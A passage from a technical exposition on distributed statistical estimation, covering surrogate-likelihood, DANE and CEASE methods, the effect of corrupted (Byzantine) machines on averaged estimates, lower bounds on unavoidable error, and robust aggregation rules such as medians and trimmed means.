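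The main drawback is the size of the second message. A Hessian has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, so with 100 coefficients each machine sends 5,150 numbers in the second round, compared with 100 in the first. Sending that many is trivial on most networks, but sending a Hessian for hundreds of thousands of coefficients, as in the click-prediction model, is not.

Medical studies usually have few coefficients, so the Hessians are small. *An Accurate and Privacy-Preserving Single-Communication Federated Inference Algorithm* (Montagnani, Coolen and Jonker, 2026) has each centre send its local estimate and Hessian in the first round. The server averages the estimates, using the Hessians as weights so that centres with more information count for more. An optional second round adds a Newton step. Weighting alone doesn't remove the bias. For the exponential rate with 100 waits on each machine, it changes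 an estimate about 1% too high into one about 1% too low. The third derivatives of the local losses, which describe their skewness, can correct for this. In simulations based on real data, Montagnani and colleagues found that using them made the one-round estimate more accurate. The number of distinct third derivatives grows from 220 for ten coefficients to 171,700 for a hundred.

### The surrogate likelihood

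*Communication-Efficient Distributed Statistical Inference* (Jordan, Lee and Yang, 2016) describes a method that uses curvature without sending any Hessians. It takes the gradient of the loss from all the machines and the higher derivatives from just one.

Let θ₀ be any starting estimate, such as the average or the local estimate of machine 1, and write ⟨a, b⟩ for the sum of the products of the coordinates of a and b. The derivation begins with the Taylor expansion of the pooled loss around θ₀:

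F(θ) = F(θ₀) + ⟨∇F(θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩ + terms with second and higher derivatives of F.

The pooled gradient ∇F(θ₀) takes one round and d numbers per machine, so the method keeps it. The higher derivatives would take d² numbers or more, so the method replaces them with the derivatives of F₁, the loss on machine 1. Nobody has to compute these derivatives one by one. The loss F₁ has a Taylor expansion of the same form, so all its terms from the second order upwards add up to

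F₁(θ) − F₁(θ₀) − ⟨∇F₁(θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩.

Putting this sum in place of the higher terms of F, and dropping everything that doesn't depend on θ, gives the surrogate loss

F̃(θ) = F₁(θ) − ⟨θ, ∇F₁(θ₀) − ∇F(θ₀)⟩.

When the loss is minus the log-likelihood, −F̃ is the surrogate likelihood. Machine 1 minimises F̃ using only its own data and the pooled gradient. With one parameter, F̃ is machine 1's loss curve plus a straight line, chosen so that the slope of F̃ at θ₀ equals the pooled slope. If θ₀ is the pooled estimate, that slope is zero and the minimum of F̃ is at θ₀, so further rounds leave θ̂ unchanged.

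To save computation, machine 1 can take a single Newton step with its own Hessian,

θ₁ = θ₀ − [∇²F₁(θ₀)]⁻¹ ∇F(θ₀),

for which Jordan and colleagues proved an error bound of the same form. The full minimisation can be better if θ₀ is far off. In the exponential example F₁(θ) = θx̄₁ − log θ, where x̄₁ is the mean wait on machine 1, and the two gradients in the surrogate differ by x̄₁ − x̄. The surrogate is therefore θx̄ − log θ, which is exactly the pooled loss, and its minimum is θ̂ wherever the search started. A Newton step from three times the pooled rate, in contrast, gives a negative rate. The surrogate is exact here because the data affect only the slope of the loss and not its curvature. In most regressions the curvature depends on the predictors, so machine 1's curvature differs from the pooled curvature by chance.

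### Why a few rounds are enough

How quickly the estimate approaches θ̂ depends on this difference in curvature. Suppose the losses are quadratic, with Hessian H₁ on machine 1 and H for the pooled data. Setting the gradient of the surrogate to zero gives H₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + H(θ₀ − θ̂) = 0, and therefore

θ₁ − θ̂ = H₁⁻¹(H₁ − H)(θ₀ − θ̂).

H₁ is an average over n observations, so it typically differs from H by order 1/√n, and each round multiplies the distance to θ̂ by a factor of that order. For other smooth losses, the curvature also changes between θ₀ and θ̂, which adds a term proportional to the squared distance. Jordan and colleagues proved that the factor is still of order 1/√n if θ₀ is within about 1/√n of the true parameter, as a local estimate normally is.

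This factor determines how many rounds are needed. A local estimate starts at a distance of about 1/√n from θ̂. Ignoring constants, t rounds reduce the distance to 1/n^((t+1)/2), which must be no larger than the statistical error of 1/√N. This requires n^(t+1) ≥ N. Since N = mn, this is the same as n^t ≥ m, or t ≥ log m / log n. For a million observations, one round is enough with up to 1,000 machines, two with 10,000 and five with 100,000.

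The average is a better starting point than a local estimate because its distance from θ̂ is only about 1/n, but computing it takes a round of communication. One surrogate step then leaves a distance of order 1/n^(3/2), which is below 1/√N for up to about N^(2/3) machines. The subsampling correction has the same limit but adds variance. Fan, Guo and Wang (2019) showed in *Communication-Efficient Accurate Statistical Estimation* that, with d coefficients and well-conditioned predictors, keeping the distance below 1/√N requires n³ to be much larger than Nd², apart from logarithms. Going from 10 to 100 coefficients therefore raises the required n almost fivefold.

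### An example with one covariate

Constants matter when n is small. Take least squares with one covariate, noise with standard deviation 1, N = 1,000,000 observations and n = 100 on each of 10,000 machines. Let the pooled curvature, the mean squared value of the covariate, be 1. If the covariate is normally distributed, the curvature on a single machine has a standard deviation of √(2/100) = 0.14, so a curvature of 1.14 on machine 1 is an ordinary deviation. Each round multiplies the distance to the pooled estimate by

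1 − 1/1.14 ≈ 0.12.

Machine 1's local estimate has a typical error of 1/√100 = 0.1. If it starts 0.1 away from the pooled estimate, the distance falls to 0.012 after one round, 0.0015 after two and 0.0002 after three. The pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.001, so two rounds bring the distance to the same order of magnitude as that error, as the formula predicts, and a third brings it well below.

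Gao and colleagues point out that the result depends on the choice of machine 1. With a curvature of 0.86, the factor is −0.16, so the estimate overshoots a little in each round but still converges quickly. The lowest curvature among 10,000 such machines would be around 0.55, which gives a factor of about −0.8. With that machine as machine 1, the server would need more than 20 rounds. Below 0.5, the factor falls below −1 and the estimate moves further away in each round. At 0.4, a distance of 0.1 becomes 0.15 and then 0.225.

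Machine 1's curvature almost never falls below half the pooled value with 100 observations, but it does about 11% of the time with ten. With many coefficients, it must exceed half the pooled curvature in every direction. If the predictors are normal and d is large, the ratio of machine 1's curvature to the pooled curvature ranges from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² across directions. Convergence then requires about 12 observations per coefficient on machine 1. With 100 per coefficient, each round multiplies the distance in the slowest direction by about 0.23, so three rounds reduce it roughly eightyfold.

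### Intervals and experiments

After enough rounds, the surrogate estimate has the same limiting normal distribution as the pooled estimate, with the covariance matrix Σ = V⁻¹SV⁻¹ from the previous section. Jordan and colleagues give two ways to estimate Σ, both of which estimate the Hessian V from the data on machine 1. The first also estimates S, the variability of the gradients, from that machine's n observations. The second estimates S from the m local gradients at the final estimate, as n/m times the sum of each gradient multiplied by its transpose. The second method needs one more exchange of gradients, but works better when there are many more machines than observations on each.

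Using one machine's curvature also affects the width of the confidence intervals. In the one-covariate example with known noise, an interval based on machine 1's curvature of 1.14 is about 6% too short and covers the true value about 93.4% of the time instead of 95%. Extra rounds don't correct this, because they improve only the centre of the interval.

Jordan and colleagues tested the method on simulated logistic regressions with 2, 10 and 50 coefficients, starting from the average. In one set of runs, they held N at 524,288 and varied n from about 100 to 10,000. When n was large, one, two and three steps all did about as well as the pooled fit. When n was small relative to d, all three still beat the average, but repeating the step didn't improve the estimate further. In the other set, they held n fixed and increased the number of machines from 100 to 10,000. The average stopped improving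 as data were added, but one step from it gave a much more accurate estimate. With 10 coefficients and 256 observations per machine, two steps were as accurate as the pooled fit even with 10,000 machines.

They also checked the 95% intervals around the three-step estimate for ten coefficients. Coverage was close to 95% in most settings. It was too low for both kinds of interval with only 128 observations per machine, where the estimate was biased. Coverage of the interval based on the m local gradients was also too low when there were few machines. Each figure comes from 100 trials and has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is precise enough to detect serious failures but not small ones.

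A test on real data classified colour samples as skin or not skin, using 45 predictors and up to 100 machines with 2,000 samples each. The first surrogate step gave a clearly lower misclassification rate than averaging alone, and the second and third steps changed it little.

The surrogate also reduces the computation and communication needed for Bayesian inference. Samplers for a posterior distribution evaluate the likelihood thousands of times, and each evaluation on distributed data would normally require communication. Jordan and colleagues replace the pooled log-likelihood with −N × F̃(θ), so the sampler runs entirely on machine 1 and each step takes about 1/m as much computation. The result is close to the true posterior only if the surrogate has an accurate starting point, such as the three-step estimate they used in their simulations.

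### DANE: solving on every machine

While machine 1 minimises its surrogate, the other machines are idle. An earlier method, DANE (Distributed Approximate Newton), gives every machine such a problem. Shamir and colleagues introduced it in the paper that showed how averaging fails under weak curvature. In each iteration the machines send their gradients and receive the pooled gradient. Each machine i then minimises

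Fᵢ(θ) − ⟨θ, ∇Fᵢ(θ₀) − η∇F(θ₀)⟩ + (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

and the server averages the m answers. With step size η = 1 and μ = 0, machine 1's problem is exactly the surrogate of Jordan and colleagues.

Averaging the machines' answers evens out the chance differences in curvature. In the one-covariate example with normal data, the inverse of the local curvature has a mean of n/(n − 2) = 1.02. With many machines, each iteration therefore multiplies the distance by about −0.02, so a distance of 0.1 shrinks to 0.002 after one iteration and 0.00004 after two. Each iteration takes two rounds, one for the gradients and one for the answers. Two surrogate rounds on a single machine, with a typical factor of 0.14, also shrink the distance to about 0.02 of its size. DANE therefore needs about as many rounds as the single-machine method but half as many successive optimisations, and it doesn't depend on a lucky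 choice of machine. It also needs less data on each machine. For least squares with normal predictors and many machines, DANE converges when n exceeds about 2d, while the single-machine method needs about 12d.

Shamir and colleagues tested DANE on three classification datasets with a smooth, non-quadratic loss. The table gives the number of iterations DANE took to come within 10⁻⁶ of the minimum loss.

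| Dataset | 16 machines, μ = 0 | 32 machines, μ = 0 | 64 machines, μ = 0 | 64 machines, small μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COV1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| ASTRO | 6 | 12 | did not converge | 14 |
| MNIST, 4 or 7 | 5 | 6 | did not converge | 10 |

The MNIST task was to tell handwritten fours from sevens. It had 10,000 training images, so each of 64 machines had only about 156. A small μ restored convergence but slowed the easy cases, and the right value had to be found by trial. With 64 machines, ADMM, a general-purpose method that doesn't use the similarity between the machines' data, took 20 to 31 iterations.

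The theory behind DANE was weaker than these results. For quadratic losses, Shamir and colleagues proved that the number of iterations grows at most like κ²/n, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. For other losses, their guarantee was no better than the one for gradient descent, which steps downhill by a fixed multiple of the slope and needs a number of rounds proportional to κ.

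Yuan and Li (2019), in *On Convergence of Distributed Approximate Newton Methods*, closed part of this gap. In a logistic regression with 200 predictors and 250 observations on each of four machines, they saw a common version of DANE zigzag in its first rounds. They added a line search, which shortens a step until it lowers the pooled loss enough. This guarantees convergence from any starting point for smooth losses with a minimum curvature, though the machines must send their loss values for each check. For quadratic losses, they also proved a better bound of κ/√n by letting only one machine solve its problem. With a million observations on 100 machines and curvature ranging from 0.001 to 1, the original bound is 100 iterations and the new one is 10, leaving out constants and logarithms. An accelerated form of gradient descent needs about 32. Averaging the machines' answers did better in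 simulations, and the new bound doesn't show that averaging is harmful, since it comes from a different proof.

### CEASE: protection against a poor start or a small n

Fan and colleagues studied the same term that rescued DANE in the 64-machine experiments. Their method, CEASE (Communication-Efficient Accurate Statistical Estimators), adds a proximal term to the surrogate, a penalty on moving far from the current estimate θₜ:

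F̃(θ) + (a/2)‖θ − θₜ‖².

The CEASE paper writes α for the constant a. The proximal term is centred on the current estimate, so it vanishes at θ̂ and changes only the path to the final answer, whereas an ordinary penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero would change the answer itself. One version of CEASE solves on one machine, and the other averages the answers of all machines.

With one parameter and a pooled curvature of 1, the factor per round becomes 1 − 1/(h₁ + a), where h₁ is machine 1's curvature. If h₁ is 0.4, the plain surrogate diverges with a factor of −1.5. Setting a = 0.2 gives a factor of −0.67, and a = 0.6 gives zero. With a = 10, the factor is 0.90, so the method converges, but slowly. If h₁ is 1.14, adding a = 0.01 raises the factor only from 0.12 to 0.13, so a small proximal term barely slows convergence when the surrogate already works well.

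In general, the convergence guarantee depends on δ, the largest difference between a local Hessian and the pooled one, and on ρ, the smallest pooled curvature. Without the proximal term, Fan and colleagues guarantee convergence if every local loss has a minimum curvature above δ. With it, they guarantee convergence for any a ≥ 4δ²/ρ if the starting estimate lies in a region where these curvature bounds hold. They recommend setting a on the order of δ²/ρ, which keeps convergence fast when the local losses are similar. In the one-covariate example, with δ = 0.14 and ρ = 1, the smallest a covered by the guarantee is about 0.08. At that value, the theorem guarantees only that each round multiplies the error by at most 0.91, while the actual factor for a local curvature of 1.14 is 0.18. An analyst doesn't know δ and ρ in advance, so a still needs some tuning. For logistic regression, Fan and colleagues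 used a = 0.15d/n.

The comparison used logistic regressions with 100 predictors and 10,000 observations, split over 5, 10 or 40 machines. Each run started from either the average of the local estimates or zero. Only the two versions of CEASE with a proximal term converged quickly in every case. ADMM and accelerated gradient descent always made progress, but slowly. The versions of CEASE without the proximal term often failed when each machine had few observations or the starting point was poor. With 1,000 observations on each of ten machines, the version that averages converged without the term, but the version that solves on a single machine did not.

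The same pattern appeared when classifying 4,600 emails as spam or not by 57 features, with 3,600 emails used for training and the average as the starting point. Without a proximal term, solving on one machine worked when five machines each held 720 emails, but failed when each machine held 360 or 180. The boundary lies between 6 and 13 emails per feature on each machine, in line with the rough figure of 12 for least squares.

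### Choosing the number of rounds

The amount of communication differs widely between the methods. For 100 coefficients, each machine sends the following:

| Method | Rounds | Numbers sent by each machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 1 | 100 |
| Average, then one Newton step with all Hessians | 2 | 5,250 |
| Average, then t surrogate steps | 1 + t | 100 × (1 + t) |
| Average, then t iterations of DANE or of CEASE with averaging | 1 + 2t | 100 × (1 + 2t) |

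Averaging alone is adequate when m is far below √N and each machine has many observations per coefficient, or when the only aim is prediction and a small loss of accuracy doesn't matter. Otherwise a second round is usually worth the extra communication, and it also checks the first. If one step moves every coefficient by only a small fraction of its standard error, the average was good enough. If the step is larger than a standard error, an interval centred on the average would have been badly misplaced.

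When the model has a few dozen coefficients, the full Newton step is the natural choice for the second round, because its messages are still small and it doesn't depend on any one machine's curvature. This suits hospitals, where extra rounds are often the main burden. To save rounds in such networks, Jeffrey Zhang's *Enhancing Federated Learning Methods with Third-Order Optimization* (2026) replaces Newton steps with steps based on third derivatives, which need more computation at each site but bring the estimate closer to the pooled one.

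With thousands of coefficients or more, Hessians are too large to send, which leaves the surrogate methods. The plain surrogate is the simplest choice when one machine has at least a hundred observations per coefficient, and the machine with the most data should supply the curvature. With fewer observations, averaging the answers and adding a proximal term are sensible precautions. If n is smaller than d, the proximal term is essential, because the local loss is flat in some directions and the surrogate may have no minimum. All of this assumes that the machines' data come from one distribution, since otherwise machine 1's curvature can be wrong even with unlimited data.

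The server can use the sizes of the steps to decide when to stop. If successive steps shrink by a roughly constant factor c, the remaining distance to θ̂ is about c/(1 − c) times the last step. In the one-covariate example, the first two steps are 0.088 and 0.011, so c is 0.12 and the remaining distance is 0.0015. That is larger than the standard error of 0.001, so a third round is worthwhile but a fourth is not. If the steps grow, the server should go back to the average and add or increase the proximal term.

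## How corrupted machines distort the result

Averaging and the few-round methods use every message without checking it. In the average of m local estimates, each message has weight 1/m, so an error in one message moves the average by 1/m of that error, and nothing limits how large the error can be.

### What wrong messages do to the average

In the standard example, the true mean is 0 and there are 100 machines, with a local standard error of 0.01 and a pooled standard error of 0.001. If one machine reports 1,000, the average moves by 10, or 10,000 pooled standard errors. Anyone who controls that machine and sees the other 99 messages can set the average to any exact value. To make it 0.5, the machine sends 50 minus the sum of the other messages.

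A server would easily notice a report of 1,000, but it could miss ten machines that each report 0.03, three local standard errors too high. The farthest of 100 honest reports is usually almost that far from the true mean, so no single report looks alarming. Together, the ten reports move the average by 10 × 0.03/100 = 0.003, three times the pooled standard error, and the usual 95% confidence interval then contains the true mean only about 14% of the time.

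If a share α of the m machines report values k local standard errors too high, the average moves by αk/√n, or αk√m pooled standard errors. For fixed α and k, the error therefore grows relative to the pooled standard error as machines are added. For example, if 10% of 10,000 machines report values 0.03 too high, the average is off by 0.003. This is 30 times the pooled standard error of 0.0001, so the confidence interval is narrow and misses the true value.

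Large systems are also more likely to contain a faulty machine. Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, warn that a single anomalous local estimate can spoil the average, and that this can be a serious problem when there are many machines. If each machine independently has a 0.1% chance of sending a badly wrong value, the chance of at least one such value is about 10% with 100 machines, 63% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 10,000.

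Moderate errors also do harm in practice. When Yin and colleagues gave 2 of 40 machines wrong labels for handwritten digits, the accuracy of a classifier trained on averaged gradients fell from 88.0% to 76.8%.

Weighted averages can be even more fragile, because a corrupted machine can misreport its weight as well as its estimate. Suppose the server weights each local estimate by the amount of information the machine reports having. If one machine sends an estimate of 0.03 and reports 100 times as much information as each of the others, it gets about half the total weight and moves the average by 0.015, compared with 0.0003 under equal weights. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) describes both plain and weighted averaging as often fragile.

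### Missing messages, bad observations and wrong messages

Averaging still works well when a machine crashes and sends nothing, as long as the crashes are unrelated to the data. If ten of the 100 machines send nothing, the server averages the other 90, and the standard error rises by 5%, from 0.00100 to 0.00105. But if the machines with the most unusual data are also the slowest, leaving them out causes bias. The software must also recognise a missing message. If the true mean is 5 and the software records ten missing estimates as zeros, the average falls to 4.5, an error of 500 pooled standard errors.

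Bad observations are a different problem, and each machine can often deal with them itself. Suppose that one observation in 10,000 on every machine reads 100 because of a misplaced decimal point. Each local mean is then too high by about 0.01, and so is their average, because the errors all have the same sign and don't cancel.

A machine can limit the effect by minimising the Huber loss instead of the squared error. This loss is quadratic for small deviations and linear beyond a threshold, so a distant observation influences the estimate no more than one at the threshold. With a commonly used threshold of 1.345 standard deviations, the bad observation moves each local estimate by only 0.00016. When the data are clean and normal, the Huber estimate has about 5% more variance than the squared-error estimate.

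Rosenblatt and Nadler point out that an average of local Huber estimates is as good as a pooled Huber estimate to first order. It is therefore enough to handle outliers on each machine if no machine is likely to have a high proportion of them and machine failure is not a concern. The proportion matters because the Huber loss limits the effect of each bad observation but doesn't remove it. If 1% of the observations on every machine equal 100, each Huber estimate is about 0.017 too high, and averaging doesn't reduce this error.

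A robust loss doesn't help when all the data on a machine are wrong in the same way. If one of 100 hospitals records body weight in pounds, it sends a mean of 176 instead of 80 kilograms, and the average over the hospitals rises by almost a kilogram. The hospital's observations are all on the same scale, so none of them stands out as an outlier under the Huber loss, and the server receives a wrong message even though the hospital's software worked correctly.

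Errors can also occur in the calculation or transmission after a machine has handled its data properly. A standard 64-bit number format stores 0.01 as 1.28 × 2⁻⁷. Flipping the lowest exponent bit changes it to 0.02, which moves the average over 100 machines by only 0.0001, but flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 10³⁰⁶.

Hardware in large systems sometimes gives wrong results without signalling an error. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such faults could affect the training of a Gemini-sized model every one to two weeks. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports effects on language models ranging from what looks like harmless numerical noise to lasting changes in the parameters.

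No local loss function can prevent such errors, because they arise after the machine has minimised its loss. Only the server can limit their effect, through how it combines the messages.

### Corruption in the few-round methods

The surrogate likelihood combines machine 1's loss with the average gradient of all the machines, so wrong gradients distort it. Suppose the server's combined gradient is the pooled gradient plus an error e, which stays the same from round to round. Starting from the current estimate θₜ, machine 1 then minimises

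F₁(θ) − ⟨θ, ∇F₁(θₜ) − ∇F(θₜ) − e⟩.

The iterations settle at a point where this minimum is θₜ itself. There the two gradients of F₁ cancel, which leaves

∇F(θₜ) + e = 0.

With one parameter and a pooled curvature of h, the pooled gradient near the pooled estimate θ̂ is about h times the distance from θ̂, so the iterations settle at about θ̂ − e/h. With d parameters the shift is −H⁻¹e, where H is the pooled Hessian, so an error of a given size shifts the result most when it lies in a direction of low curvature. Machine 1's own curvature affects how fast the iterations settle, but neither it nor the proximal term in CEASE changes where they settle.

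The one-covariate example from the previous section has 10,000 machines with 100 observations each, a pooled curvature of 1 and a curvature of 1.14 on machine 1. The local slopes have a standard error of 0.1. If a tenth of the machines send slopes that are just one standard error too low, then e = −0.01. Starting 0.1 above the pooled estimate, the distance changes as follows:

| Rounds | Distance, all machines honest | Distance, 10% corrupted |
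| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 0.0123 | 0.0211 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.0114 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.0000 | 0.0100 |

The corrupted run ends ten pooled standard errors from the pooled estimate, and more rounds don't bring it closer. Its steps shrink by the same factor of 0.12 per round as in the honest run, so a stopping rule based on step size is met as usual and doesn't reveal that the run has converged to the wrong point.

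Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, proved a bound of this form for versions of the method that combine the gradients robustly. After T rounds, the distance to θ̂ is at most

(δ/ρ)ᵀ × (starting distance) + 2Δ/(ρ − δ),

where δ limits how far machine 1's Hessian is from the Hessian of the expected loss, ρ is the smallest pooled curvature, and Δ limits the error in the combined gradient. The first term shrinks with every round, while the second stays. With δ = 0.14, ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.023, about twice the actual error in the example.

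The excess loss follows the same pattern as the distance. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) treats corruption as a special case of optimisation with inexact gradients. If the squared error of the gradient is at most ζ² and the smallest curvature is μ, surrogate-type methods end with an excess loss of order ζ²/μ. This agrees with the calculation above, since the excess loss at a distance of e/h is e²/(2h).

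In another experiment, 40 honest machines and one corrupted machine trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits. The loss settled above its minimum, as the theory predicts, even though the server used a robust rule to combine the gradients. Machine 1 therefore does not need to solve its problem very precisely in each round, since numerical errors much smaller than the corruption error do not affect the final accuracy.

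These calculations assume a constant error, but corrupted machines can change their messages from round to round. With plain averaging, a single corrupted machine that knows the other gradients can make the combined gradient zero at any chosen point, and the iterations may then converge there. It can also prevent convergence by sending ever larger gradients.

Machine 1 supplies all the information about curvature. The one-covariate iterations diverge if its curvature is less than half the pooled curvature, which a mistake in units can cause. Suppose the pooled curvature is 1 and machine 1's correct data would give the same value. If its covariate values are recorded at half their true size, its curvature falls to 0.25, and each round multiplies the gap between the estimate and the end point by 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. A gap of 0.1 then grows in size to 0.3, 0.9 and 2.7. If the values are recorded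 at twice their true size, the curvature is 4 and the factor is 0.75, so the iterations still converge, but more slowly.

A hostile machine 1 can distort the result without such a mistake, because it computes the new estimate and can report a false one. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that machine 1 is honest. If the server picks machine 1 at random, this assumption fails with probability α.

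Methods that exchange more information give corrupted machines more ways to distort the result. In DANE, the server averages the machines' gradients and then their local solutions, so a corrupted machine can distort each iteration twice. In a Newton step that averages all the machines' Hessians, a corrupted machine can also send a false curvature. Suppose 99 of 100 machines correctly send a curvature of 1 and the last sends −98.9. The average is then 0.001, and the server takes a step 1,000 times too long.

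### The error that no method can avoid

A server that always reported zero would be immune to corrupted messages, as Yin and colleagues remark, but its estimate would be useless. They asked how accurate an estimate can be if it must also withstand corruption, and proved what Wang and colleagues call the first statistical lower bound for this setting. For the mean of a normal distribution with d coordinates, each with a standard deviation of order 1, every method has an error of at least the order of

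α/√n + √(d/N)

with a probability that doesn't shrink as the data grow. The second term is the ordinary sampling error, which remains even if all the machines are honest and the data are in one place. The first term is the unavoidable corruption error.

The proof shows that corrupted machines can make two different true means produce the same distribution of messages. It compares two possible means of a single coordinate, μ₁ and a slightly larger μ₂. An honest machine's local mean follows the bell curve φ₁ if the true mean is μ₁, and φ₂ if it is μ₂. The curves overlap almost completely, but φ₂ is a little higher on the right and φ₁ on the left.

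If the true mean is μ₁, the corrupted machines send values from the region on the right where φ₂ exceeds φ₁, with a density proportional to the difference. This fills in the part of φ₂ that the honest messages lack. If the true mean is μ₂, they send values from the left and fill in the missing part of φ₁. In both cases, the density of a message from a randomly chosen machine is

(1 − α) × the larger of φ₁ and φ₂.

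The server sees the same distribution either way, so it cannot tell which mean is the true one.

The share of corrupted machines determines how far apart the two means can be. Half the area between the curves is their total variation distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. The corrupted messages exactly fill the gap when this distance equals α/(1 − α). For normal data with standard deviation σ, the two means are then

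2 × (σ/√n) × Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − α)))

apart, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

In the standard example with α = 0.1, the total variation distance is 0.1/0.9 = 0.111, and Φ⁻¹(0.556) is 0.14, so the two means are 2 × 0.01 × 0.14 = 0.0028 apart. No estimate can be less than 0.0014 from both. Whatever method the server uses, its error is therefore 0.0014 or more at least half of the time for at least one of the two means. The proof by Yin and colleagues uses a simpler inequality, which gives a distance between the means of at least 2ασ/√n, or 0.0020 here.

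The messages that cause this error are hard to detect. If the true mean is 0, the corrupted machines report values that are on average 0.014 too high, which is only 1.4 local standard errors. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the corrupted machines knowing the true mean. A guarantee against arbitrary messages has to cover these messages too.

The number of machines doesn't appear in the calculation, so adding more machines with the same share of corruption doesn't lower this limit. More communication doesn't lower it either, because a corrupted machine can invent data even if every machine sends all its observations. Only a smaller α or more observations per machine reduces the limit. The table shows the limit for n = 10,000, with the error also expressed in pooled standard errors.

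| Corrupted share α | Unavoidable error | In pooled standard errors, 100 machines | In pooled standard errors, 10,000 machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 0.0014 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.20 | 0.0032 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.30 | 0.0057 | 5.7 | 57 |
| 0.40 | 0.0097 | 9.7 | 97 |
| 0.49 | 0.0206 | 21 | 206 |

The loss of accuracy is modest with 100 machines if only a few are corrupted, but with 10,000 machines, even 1% corruption adds more error than sampling does. Zhou and colleagues note that protecting against corruption reduces accuracy only slightly if the fraction of corrupted machines, α, is at most of the order of 1/√m, where m is the number of machines. That is about 10 machines out of 100, or 100 out of 10,000.

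The error also depends on how the corruption is distributed. If 10% of the observations on every machine are corrupted, instead of all the observations on 10% of the machines, the formula applies with n = 1, and the unavoidable error is 0.14, a hundred times larger. When whole machines are corrupted, the local means from uncorrupted machines are precise, so a wrong message has to be close to them to go unnoticed. A single corrupted observation can be much further off and still look normal.

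Yin and colleagues assume that each machine is corrupted independently with probability α. With 100 machines and α = 0.1, the number of corrupted machines has mean 10 and standard deviation 3. They proved their result only for this random number, but expect it to hold for a fixed number too. The difference matters little when there are many machines.

### Why fewer than half the machines may be corrupted

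The unavoidable error grows faster and faster as α approaches one half. At α = 0.5, α/(1 − α) equals 1, the largest possible total variation distance, and two normal curves approach that distance only when they are very far apart. As in the earlier example with 50 machines near 0 and 50 near 5, the server cannot identify the honest group, so no method can guarantee a finite error. Below one half, a guarantee is possible because, as Minsker and Strawn note, the median of the local estimates stays stable as long as at least half of the machines work as expected.

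The limit can be lower when the honest machines' data differ. Gaucher and colleagues restate a theorem by Allouah and others that a guarantee is possible only if α is at most 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how much the disagreement between honest gradients grows as their average gets larger. The limit is one half when the disagreement doesn't grow (B = 0) and one third when B = 1.

A server can avoid the limit only if it has another reason to trust a particular machine. If machine 1 is known to be honest, the server can use that machine's estimate alone, with a standard error of 0.01. In the standard example, the unavoidable error at α = 0.4 is already about that large, so by then the other 99 machines may add little.

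## Replacing the average by a robust rule in a single round

A server can limit the harm from corrupted machines by replacing the average of the m local estimates with a rule that a few extreme values cannot move far. Each machine still sends its estimate once, as in one-shot averaging. Such rules lose some precision when every machine is honest, and they differ in how many corrupted machines they tolerate.

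### The median and the trimmed mean

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the m reported values of each coordinate and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two if m is even. The rule has no tuning parameters. In each coordinate, the result stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half the machines are corrupted.

The median of many normally distributed reports has π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the variance of their mean, because the median uses only whether each report lies above or below the middle, not how far away it is. In the standard example of 100 machines with a local standard error of 0.01, replacing the mean with the median raises the standard error from 0.0010 to 0.0013.

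Suppose the true mean is 0 and ten of the 100 machines report very high values. The median of the 100 reports is then about the 50th smallest of the 90 honest ones, so 5/9 of the honest reports lie below it. In a normal distribution, that point is 0.14 standard deviations above the mean, so the median moves by 0.0014. This equals the error that no method can avoid when α = 0.1. More extreme values would not move the median further, because it depends only on the number of reports on each side.

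The trimmed mean discards the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values in each coordinate and averages the rest. With β = 0.1, the server averages 80 of the 100 reports. If all 100 are honest and normally distributed, the trimmed mean's variance is only 6% higher than the plain mean's. If ten corrupted reports are very high, the server discards them along with the ten lowest honest reports, so the remaining 80 are too high by 0.0021 on average.

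The trimmed mean works only if β is at least α. With β = 0.05, five of the ten very high values would stay in the average and could move it any distance. A larger β protects against more corrupted machines but makes the estimate less precise. At β = 0.25 the variance is 20% above that of the mean, and as β approaches one half the trimmed mean becomes the median.

### The geometric median and the Huber estimate

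The geometric median of the local estimates is the point in d-dimensional space with the smallest sum of distances to them. It reduces to the ordinary median when there is only one parameter. There is no general formula for more parameters, but the problem is convex. A common algorithm repeatedly takes a weighted average of the local estimates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its distance from the current answer. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) notes that the solution is unique unless all the points lie on a line, and that an approximate solution is also robust.

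Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, compute the geometric median with a fixed number of ordinary averages. Their method works with secure averaging, in which the server learns only the average of the messages, but it takes more than one round because each average requires a new exchange.

The geometric median gets closer to the mean in precision as the number of parameters grows. If the coordinates are independent and normal with equal variances, its variance exceeds that of the mean by 57% for one parameter, 27% for two and 5% for ten. In many dimensions, the honest reports are all at nearly the same distance from the centre, so the geometric median gives them nearly equal weights.

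Corrupted machines cause a larger error when there are more parameters. Suppose there are 100 parameters and ten of the 100 machines report very high values for all of them. The coordinate-wise median moves by 0.0014 in each coordinate, a Euclidean distance of 0.014. The geometric median moves by about 0.011. Both distances grow like √d, where d is the number of parameters. Filtering methods for high dimensions are designed to avoid this growth.

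The geometric median also depends on the units of the coefficients. If one coefficient has much larger errors than the others, its errors dominate the distances, so the server should first put the coefficients on comparable scales.

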